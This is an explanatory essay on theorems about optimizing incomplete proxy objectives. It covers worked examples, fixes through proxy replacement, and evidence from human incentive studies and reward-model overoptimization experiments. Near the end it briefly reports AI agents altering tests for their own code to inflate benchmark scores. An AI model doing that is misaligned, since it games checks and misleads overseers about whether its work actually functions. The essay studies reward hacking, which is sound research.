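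At (1, 1, 7, 7), the most sensitive attributes are ad revenue and engagement quality, so the designers started with the right proxy. If the system cuts diversity and well-being equally, all four sensitivities become equal at (5, 5, 5, 5), where true utility is 20. The designers should switch the system off there.

If the system instead takes resources only from diversity, it reaches (4.12, 4.12, 4.12, 7), where true utility is 19.37 and ad revenue, engagement quality and diversity are equally sensitive. Designers who can mention only two attributes have no guaranteed way to improve on this, because Theorem 3 requires the mentioned attributes to be strictly more sensitive than the rest. Replacing the proxy can therefore stop helping before the system reaches the best state.

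Proposition 4 adds a limit on the agent's speed. If the agent can't leave the safe region before the next check, every period brings an improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe this as requiring that the agent not change the world too quickly for people to react.

The safe region shrinks as the agent approaches the best state. At about (4.9, 4.9, 5.1, 5.1), true utility is 19.996 and the best state is only 0.2 units away. An agent that travels one unit before the next check overshoots, and true utility drops to 19.94. The loss is small here because utility is nearly flat around its peak.

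### Trading the most sensitive attribute against the least

Proposition 5 combines the two remedies. At each check, the principal finds the most and the least sensitive attributes and gives the agent a proxy that includes only those two. The agent holds the other attributes constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this leads to the best feasible state.

In the recommender example, ad revenue and engagement quality tie for most sensitive at (1, 1, 7, 7), and diversity and well-being tie for least. Suppose the designers pick ad revenue and diversity. These two attributes have 50 units of budget between them, and the system maximizes their sum by splitting it equally:

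| Step | Attributes in the proxy | New state | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |
| 1 | Ad revenue and diversity | (5, 1, 5, 7) | 18 |
| 2 | Engagement quality and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

The system reaches the best feasible state even though every proxy in the table is incomplete. Holding every unmentioned attribute constant brought no improvement from this starting state when the proxy mentioned ad revenue and engagement quality, because neither could be usefully traded for the other. A useful trade is possible when the proxy pairs a sensitive attribute with an insensitive one.

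Most starting states take more steps. From (1, 3, 5, 8.06), which also uses the whole budget, the first three exchanges raise true utility from 17.06 to 19.49, then 19.91, then 19.97. Further exchanges bring it arbitrarily close to 20.

The proof has two parts. True utility never falls and can't exceed its highest feasible value, so it converges. If it converged to a state with unequal sensitivities or unused resources, another exchange would improve on it, so in the final state the agent has used the whole budget and all sensitivities are equal. With concave utility and convex cost, no feasible state can be better than that one. (In the published proof, two lines have the derivatives of U and C the wrong way round, but the argument works once they are swapped back.)

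The proof overlooks the floors. Suppose x + y + z can be at most 10, every floor is zero, and true utility is

U = −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ − 0.001e⁻ᶻ.

At (6, 4, 0), y is the most sensitive attribute and z is the least, so the principal chooses those two. But z is already at its floor and there is no spare budget, so the agent can't do anything. The process is stuck, although moving one unit from x to y would raise true utility from −0.022 to −0.014. The principal can avoid this by choosing the least sensitive attribute *that is above its floor*.

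### What does the principal have to know?

One reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that the principal can't find the most sensitive attributes without knowing the true utility function, and a principal who knew it could just give it to the agent. The principal would also need to know the cost function, which is hard to learn in a complex environment. The reviewer thought that specifying objectives is hard largely because people don't know which attributes matter most to them.

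Neth makes similar objections to Proposition 5. Any attribute might need to go into the proxy at some point, so the principal has to be able to measure all of them. But people use proxies because they can't measure every attribute. The agent also has to hold the other attributes constant, which is difficult if nobody can measure them.

The objections are strongest against Proposition 5, which requires the principal to rank every attribute and know exactly how to trade two of them off. Theorem 3 can require much less. If the proxy mentions only one attribute, the principal doesn't need a formula, because any increasing function of that attribute ranks states the same way. The principal only has to say where the next unit of resources would do the most good. A head teacher may be able to say that the next thousand dollars should go to heating instead of books without knowing how to write down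 a utility function for the school.

Even this question is hard to answer about things nobody can see, so frequent checks are useful only if the principal can see what the agent is taking resources from. Suppose the designers of the recommender system can't measure diversity or well-being and believe that both are still at 7. They keep ranking both last until ad revenue and engagement quality reach 7 each. If the system has cut diversity and well-being equally, both have fallen to 1 by then, and true utility has risen to 20 and fallen back to 16, where it started.

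Neth also points out that Proposition 5 assumes the compactness condition, which excludes utility functions with a lower limit. This exclusion matters less here than for Theorem 2. Replacing x + y with its sigmoid, for example, multiplies all the sensitivities in a given state by the same number. This preserves their ranking and the order of states, so the principal would choose the same proxies and the agent would end in the same state.

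Despite these objections, Neth accepts that changing the proxy over time can sometimes prevent failure. His own proposal, chill optimization, applies this idea without requiring the principal to rank attributes.

### Is interaction necessary?

The version of the paper that reviewers saw claimed to identify a scenario where interaction is necessary. One reviewer replied that the results show only that interaction is sufficient, given strong assumptions. The published abstract makes the weaker claim that some interaction is "desirable".

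The reviewer was right. Proposition 2 is a counterexample to the stronger claim, because an agent that holds unmentioned attributes constant can help the principal without any further contact. Theorem 2 does imply a weaker kind of necessity. Where it applies and nothing restricts the agent's side effects, every fixed subset proxy eventually leads to a bad outcome, so a principal who can't write a complete objective has to intervene at some point, even if only to switch the agent off.

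Marklund and colleagues' bound on the information in a safe objective has a similar limit, because it covers only objectives that the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment. They suggest continual updating as a way around the bound. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about the designer's wishes from the environment. They leave open when this would prevent a catastrophe.

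### Learning preferences along the way

In later work, the agent tries to learn what the principal wants instead of relying on the principal to state it. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (2025) studies an agent that makes repeated choices for a user with several objectives. The agent doesn't need to know in advance how the user weighs the objectives, because the user reveals the weights after each choice and the agent averages the answers. This doesn't help with an objective that nobody has listed.

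If people don't state their preferences, the agent has to infer them from behaviour, which requires an assumption about how people choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If we know only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, we can in general identify only their favourite action in each situation. To learn how much they value the alternatives, we need a stronger assumption, such as a precise mathematical version of the idea that they make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Proposition 5 needs information about these values because the agent has to know how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

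*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) comes closest to a practical version of replacing the proxy. A person writes an imperfect proxy, and an agent learns to maximize it. The person then compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an older system or a simple rule of thumb. The method learns a correction to the proxy from these comparisons, and the cycle repeats. When the proxy gives a higher score to the behaviour the person disliked, the method favours lowering that score over raising the other.

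They prove two guarantees for different versions of the method:

- For a version that explores more widely, total regret (the true reward lost compared with the best behaviour) grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. A hundred times as many rounds then means only about ten times as much total regret, so the average loss per round shrinks. This assumes that true reward is a weighted sum of known features.
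- For the simpler version that they tested, once the agent's behaviour stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This assumes error-free comparisons, and it doesn't guarantee that the behaviour will ever stop changing.

In one of the four simulated tasks, an agent sets lockdown rules during a pandemic using a subset proxy that omits the political cost of lockdowns, so the agent keeps strict rules in place even when few people are infected. The repaired proxies led to better behaviour than the reference policy on this task and on the other three, which involved traffic, blood sugar and watering tomatoes. In the blood sugar task, however, continuing to optimize the repaired proxy eventually made performance worse.

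These results partly answer the objection that the principal has to know U, because nobody had to write down the political cost or its weight. But a computer program made the comparisons using the true reward with some random error, so they always reflected political cost. A real person may overlook an attribute or be unable to see it.

Developers of language models already replace their proxies in a similar way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated this cycle four times with small models, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. In the first round, the true score fell below zero when optimization went far enough. In later rounds, the proxy followed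 the true score more closely, although the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remained after four.

The results also depended on which model each round started from. The most reliable method was to train the original language model on the improved proxy each round. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest model, it often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimization of each new proxy starts from the state in which the last one left the world, and there is no original copy to go back to. Developers may likewise be unable to restore a forest or a community that an agent has damaged.

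### Asking before acting

If some damage is permanent, the agent should get help before it acts. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, the agent can do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

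*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also considers the total irreversible damage beyond what the mentor would have caused. The goal is for this total to shrink towards zero the longer the agent operates. It isn't enough for the average damage to shrink towards zero, because the total could still grow forever.

With this approach, the principal doesn't have to rank attributes or write a utility function, and checks happen when the agent needs them instead of at fixed intervals. The mentor has to know what a safe action is, though. That requirement is reasonable when a pilot is teaching a drone to land, but less so when the agent is valuable because it does things that no person knows how to do.

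## Do people and AI systems behave as the theorems predict?

The theorems describe an agent that cares only about its proxy, but human workers care about other things too. Almost thirty years before Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, economists worked out what happens when an employer rewards only part of a job. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employees earn a fixed wage even when their employer can measure their output well.

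Supporters of paying teachers according to their students' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

Researchers have since tested the idea in factories, nursing homes and schools, and others have measured what happens when AI systems optimize flawed scores. This evidence bears on three predictions: that true utility eventually declines, that attributes the proxy omits fall to their minimum values, and that losses grow without limit.

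### Paying for one task out of two

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between tasks. The effort has a private cost C to the worker and a benefit B to the employer. The employer can't see the effort itself, only a noisy measure of it, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus of α for each unit of the measure. The worker dislikes risk, so a bonus that depends partly on luck has to come with extra pay. The employer chooses α to maximize

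B − C − ½ × r × σ² × α²,

where r is the worker's aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the noise.

Suppose the employer can measure how much effort a teacher puts into basic skills but not how much goes into creative thinking. If the teacher does some of both, the best bonus for basic skills is

α = (B₁ − k × B₂) ÷ (1 + r × σ² × D).

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on basic skills and on creative thinking, respectively. D is the rate at which extra effort on basic skills becomes harder for the teacher. The important term is k, the amount of creative teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic skills. Spending more time on one task makes the other more tiring, so the teacher does less of it. The employer should therefore pay for the benefit of the measured task minus the value of the creative teaching lost.

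For example, suppose a teacher on a fixed wage spends four hours a day teaching basic skills and four teaching creative thinking. Changing these hours by a and b, respectively, has a private cost of ½(a² + b² + ab) to the teacher. Each extra hour on basic skills then takes half an hour from creative thinking. An hour of teaching basic skills is worth 1 to the school, and the measure has no noise.

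| Value of an hour of creative thinking | Best bonus | Hours on basic skills | Hours on creative thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.67 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 3.33 | 4.33 |

In the second row, the best bonus is 0.5, which adds 0.17 to the combined benefit of school and teacher. A bonus of 1 cancels that gain, and a bonus of 1.5 leaves them 0.5 worse off than a fixed wage. In the last row, the school would like to pay teachers less when scores rise. But this wouldn't help if teachers can lower scores without effort, so the best workable bonus is zero, even though the school measures basic skills perfectly.

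If the two tasks support each other, k is negative and the best bonus is higher than for basic skills alone. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to use weak incentives therefore applies to tasks that compete for the worker's time.

Their example of a home contractor comes closest to Theorem 1. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. An hour of work is equally burdensome to the contractor whether it goes to punctuality or detail, so any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the contractor to spend no time on detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, a fixed wage is best, because the contractor then has no reason to favor punctuality and follows the homeowner's instructions.

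### How the two models differ

| | Multitask model (1991) | Proxy model (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent wants | Pay, less risk and a tolerable amount of work | A higher proxy value |
| What the tasks or attributes share | The worker's effort, which can grow at a cost | A fixed budget |
| Must one fall for another to rise? | Only if the tasks compete | Yes, once the budget is used up |
| Measurement | Noisy | Exact for the attributes the proxy mentions |
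| What the principal can change | Strength of the bonus, division of jobs, limits on other activities, ownership | The attributes in the proxy and, in the interactive version, when to replace it |
| Unmeasured attributes | Fall, stay put or rise | Fall to their floors |

The worker's own preferences account for most of the difference in the last row. In the first row of the earlier table, the school places no value on creative thinking, but the teacher spends 3.33 hours on it because more drilling would be too tiring to be worth the bonus. An agent that only maximizes the proxy has no such reason to stop.

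For the same reason, weakening the incentive doesn't change what the agent in the 2020 model does. Its best state stays the same if its proxy is multiplied or divided by a hundred. An AI developer can get an effect similar to that of a weak incentive by penalizing departures from a baseline. In Marklund and colleagues' result about small amounts of optimization, the pressure λ plays roughly the same role as the size of a worker's bonus.

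An employer can also split the work into two jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it is best to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in the other, and to pay strong incentives only in the first. The worker in the second job still does something useful, because people will do some work on a fixed wage.

This would be harder with the agents in the 2020 model, because an agent has no reason to produce y unless its proxy includes y, and the principal left y out because it was hard to measure. If the principal in the two-attribute example could measure y, it could give one agent 10 units of budget and the proxy x, and another agent 10 units and the proxy y. Each attribute would then reach 3.32, the best feasible outcome.

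Some firms behave as the multitask model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to look after it, which a manager on commission might lack. But this evidence only covers the contracts firms choose, so it doesn't show what managers would have neglected if they had been paid on commission.

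### Output and defects in Chinese factories

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) observed the neglect directly in an experiment with 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, China. The factories made clocks, alarms and GPS devices, and the workers did simple jobs such as packaging. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked at most 5% of the products for quality and didn't record who had made them.

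In one round of six to eight hours, each worker could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. In another round, the same worker received only a letter of encouragement. Half the workers had the bonus round first. The researchers hired inspectors to check every product and did not tell the workers.

Compared with the letter alone, the bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by an estimated 72.4%. But defects were rare. On average, workers made 1.2% of the possible mistakes in the letter round and 1.6% in the bonus round, an increase of a third. The 72.4% estimate compares the logarithms of each worker's hourly defect rates. About a quarter of the hours had no defects, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers added a tiny number to every rate. They report that the size of this number doesn't affect their results.

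Quality fell, as both models predict, but it stayed far above its minimum, with workers still getting more than 98% of the steps right. The employer probably gained. In the letter round, a worker made about 12 mistakes per 1,000 steps. With the bonus, the worker would complete about 1,162 steps in the same time and make about 19 mistakes. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, the employer loses only if a mistake costs more than about 25 times what a step is worth. A mistake could cost that much if it made an alarm faulty, but this is unlikely if it only left a label crooked.

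The trade-off depended on how the factory normally paid its workers. Those on a flat hourly wage raised output by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Those already paid per item (a piece rate) raised output by only 3.7%, with no significant change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that the piece-rate workers were already producing close to their maximum.

The flat-wage workers could produce more without lowering quality. The letter alone raised their output by about 21% compared with the first, ordinary round of work. Across all workers, it caused no significant rise in defects once the researchers accounted for differences between individuals. The bonus gave workers a reason to produce even more, and they achieved some of the extra output by letting quality fall.

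Whether anyone could see the quality of the work also mattered. In an earlier experiment at one of the same factories, managers could observe quality, and a bonus for quantity did not lower it. Hong and colleagues also cite a study by Chetty, Saez and Sandor (2014), in which a journal paid its referees to submit reports on time. The referees became faster, and the quality of their advice to the editor, who knew their names, didn't change, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter.

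People therefore protect some qualities that nobody pays for, perhaps because they care about their reputation or their future in the job. The 2020 model includes neither motive, and its agent would sacrifice quality even if the principal could see it happening.

### Report cards for nursing homes

A nursing home has many more attributes than a packaging job. In 2002, the US government began to publish report cards that covered some aspects of nursing home quality. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that the published scores improved while unpublished aspects of quality got worse. It found no evidence that the homes had cut staff or other inputs that quality depends on, so they seem to have moved effort from unpublished aspects to published ones.

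A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, compares changes at homes in the six states where the report cards started in April with changes at homes in the rest of the country, where they started in November. The sample was 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September. The share of residents with bladder and bowel problems, which the report cards included, fell by about one percentage point against an average of 4.6%. The share of bedridden residents also fell, while three other published measures showed no significant change.

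Inspectors also check each home against roughly 190 standards and issue a citation for each one it fails to meet. The report cards led to about 1.2 more citations per inspection, and the increase came from standards for administration and residents' quality of life. Citations for unpublished aspects of medical and nursing care hardly changed, which Lu tentatively attributes to the work those aspects share with the published measures. Whether an unpublished attribute got worse therefore depended on whether it competed with the published ones or benefited from the same work.

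An extra 1.2 citations out of 190 standards is a much smaller decline than the theorems predict, which is that every attribute left out of the proxy falls to its minimum. Lu also warns against concluding that overall quality fell, because nobody knows how much each aspect of quality matters to residents, and the published measures might have been the most important ones for their health.

Nonprofit homes responded as strongly as for-profit ones, although they had fewer citations overall. Evidently, an organization with a mission beyond profit can neglect what its report card omits. Nonprofits that relied more on donations were more likely to do worse on the unpublished standards.

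Inspections have a similar gap, because an inspector sees only what happens during the visit. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that US nursing homes reduce their effort after an inspection, when another is unlikely to come soon, and increase it as the next one approaches. Patient survival follows the same cycle. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that nearly all of the homes' responses to an inspection disappear as soon as it ends.

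In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive model, the principal sees every state since the last check, so the agent can't hide a temporary decline. Nursing home inspectors don't have that record, so homes can hide one. Care in the homes falls between inspections and then recovers, whereas the theorems predict a steady decline towards a floor.

### Teachers' bonuses in India

Unrewarded attributes can also rise. *Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh to three equal groups. In the first, each teacher could earn a bonus when their own students' mathematics and language scores improved. In the second, the bonus depended on the whole school's results, and the third had no bonuses. The average bonus was only about 3% of a teacher's annual salary.

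After two years, students in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.11 in science and 0.18 in social studies, although teachers earned no bonus for those two subjects. If teachers had moved effort out of science and social studies, scores there should have fallen.

The researchers also looked for neglect within the rewarded subjects. Students did better on both new questions and ones repeated from earlier tests, and on both conceptual and mechanical questions. There were two cases of cheating in the second year, and the researchers excluded those schools from the results.

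Joint production explains most of the gain in the unrewarded subjects, since a child who reads better can learn more science. Once Muralidharan and Sundararaman accounted for progress in mathematics and language, the bonuses had almost no separate effect on social studies. The separate effect on science in the second year was −0.054 standard deviations, though the evidence is weak. Teachers may have put slightly less effort into science, while their students' better reading more than made up for it.

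The teachers also had plenty of unused capacity. A national study had found that a quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day and that fewer than half were teaching. The bonuses didn't improve attendance, but teachers who were present taught more, and more effectively. A teacher who starts from so little effort can improve several subjects at once, just as an agent with spare budget can raise some attributes without lowering others.

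Results elsewhere are mixed. In a Kenyan experiment by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), as described by Muralidharan and Sundararaman, teacher bonuses raised test scores, but the gains disappeared after the programme ended. Glewwe and colleagues concluded that teachers had worked on short-term scores at the expense of lasting learning. Muralidharan and Sundararaman are more cautious, because the effects of almost every educational programme fade after it stops. Two American experiments with such bonuses found no effect on learning.

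### Does true utility eventually decline?

None of these field studies shows that the principal ended up worse off overall. The Chinese factories probably gained, the Indian schools clearly did, and the net effect on nursing home residents is unknown. This isn't strong evidence against the theorems, because they concern the long run and an agent that maximizes fully, while the factory bonus lasted a single day and the Indian bonus was small.

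Experiments on AI systems can push optimization much further. The classic results are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Neth cites the paper as a more realistic case of the pattern in the two-attribute example. The researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers against a smaller reward model. As optimization continued, the large model's score, which represented true utility, rose to a peak and then fell.

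They measured optimization by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized language model and the original. One method was to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. Two simple formulas fitted the change in the true score:

- choosing the best of n answers: d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

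Here a and b are positive numbers that depend on the experiment. In the first formula, the true score peaks at d = a ÷ 2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so reaching that point can take a very large number of answers. If the peak came at 100 answers, the return would come at about five million. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its original behaviour, so it can reach the declining part of the curve more easily.

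Those language models are very small by 2026 standards, but Wolf and colleagues saw the same decline in the first round of their 2025 experiment. So there is good evidence from AI systems for the prediction that true utility can rise and then decline under optimization.

However, the cause may differ from the one in the theorems. A learned reward model gives the wrong score to some answers rather than omitting an attribute that someone could name, and strong optimization finds those answers. The resulting curve looks like the one for a subset proxy, but competition for resources may not have produced it.

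Simulations in which designers leave out a known attribute match the theorems more closely. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' pandemic task, the agent kept lockdowns too strict because its proxy omitted the political damage they caused.

### Do unmentioned attributes reach their floors?

To test Theorem 1, researchers would have to measure each omitted quality separately and know the lowest value it could take. A single score for true utility isn't enough, because even a large drop could mean that one quality has collapsed or that several have declined slightly. The curves from Gao and colleagues and from Wolf and colleagues are therefore weak evidence for or against the theorem.

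Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation comes closer to the theorem's prediction. When the self-driving cars blocked the highway ramps, the cars behind them stopped, so their speed fell to its minimum. The omission was less clear-cut than in the theorem, because the proxy was an average that included speed but didn't capture how long people waited.

Marklund and colleagues mention recent reports of AI agents that altered the tests for their own code to improve their benchmark scores. An agent that can do this can score well without working code. Whether the code then becomes useless depends on whether leaving it broken frees effort for anything the agent is scored on.

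In the studies of people, no unrewarded attribute fell close to its minimum. These attributes declined modestly in the factories and nursing homes, and rose in India. One would expect this from workers who have their own preferences and whose tasks compete only partly. The field studies fit the multitask model better than Theorem 1, whose assumptions they don't meet.

### Do losses grow without limit?

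The score predicted by Gao and colleagues' formulas falls without limit as d increases. But the researchers fitted them to a limited range of optimization, so the formulas may be wrong far outside it. The score is also the output of another reward model, so a very low value might mean that the answers were terrible, or only that they were unlike the answers that model was trained on.

In the traffic simulation, whether the loss has a limit depends on how it is measured. A blocked car's speed can't fall below zero, but its delay grows for as long as it waits. Even so, a large loss in one simulation can't show that there is no limit.

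Most known failures are much milder than those the theorems describe. Marklund and colleagues argue that capable agents with fixed objectives tend towards catastrophe, but they accept that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research are benign. Their argument relies on a mathematical model of agents far more capable than the ones in those examples.

An experiment on Theorem 2 would have to vary the floors, because the theorem compares worlds with different floors. Researchers could give the same agent the same proxy in a series of simulations, each with a lower floor for one omitted attribute, and record where true utility ends up. None of the experiments described here did this. A simulation could confirm that a particular agent optimizes well enough to follow the theorem, but its designers would have to build in the low floors, so it would not show how low floors are in the real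 world. Those will differ between a forest, a power grid and a nursing home.
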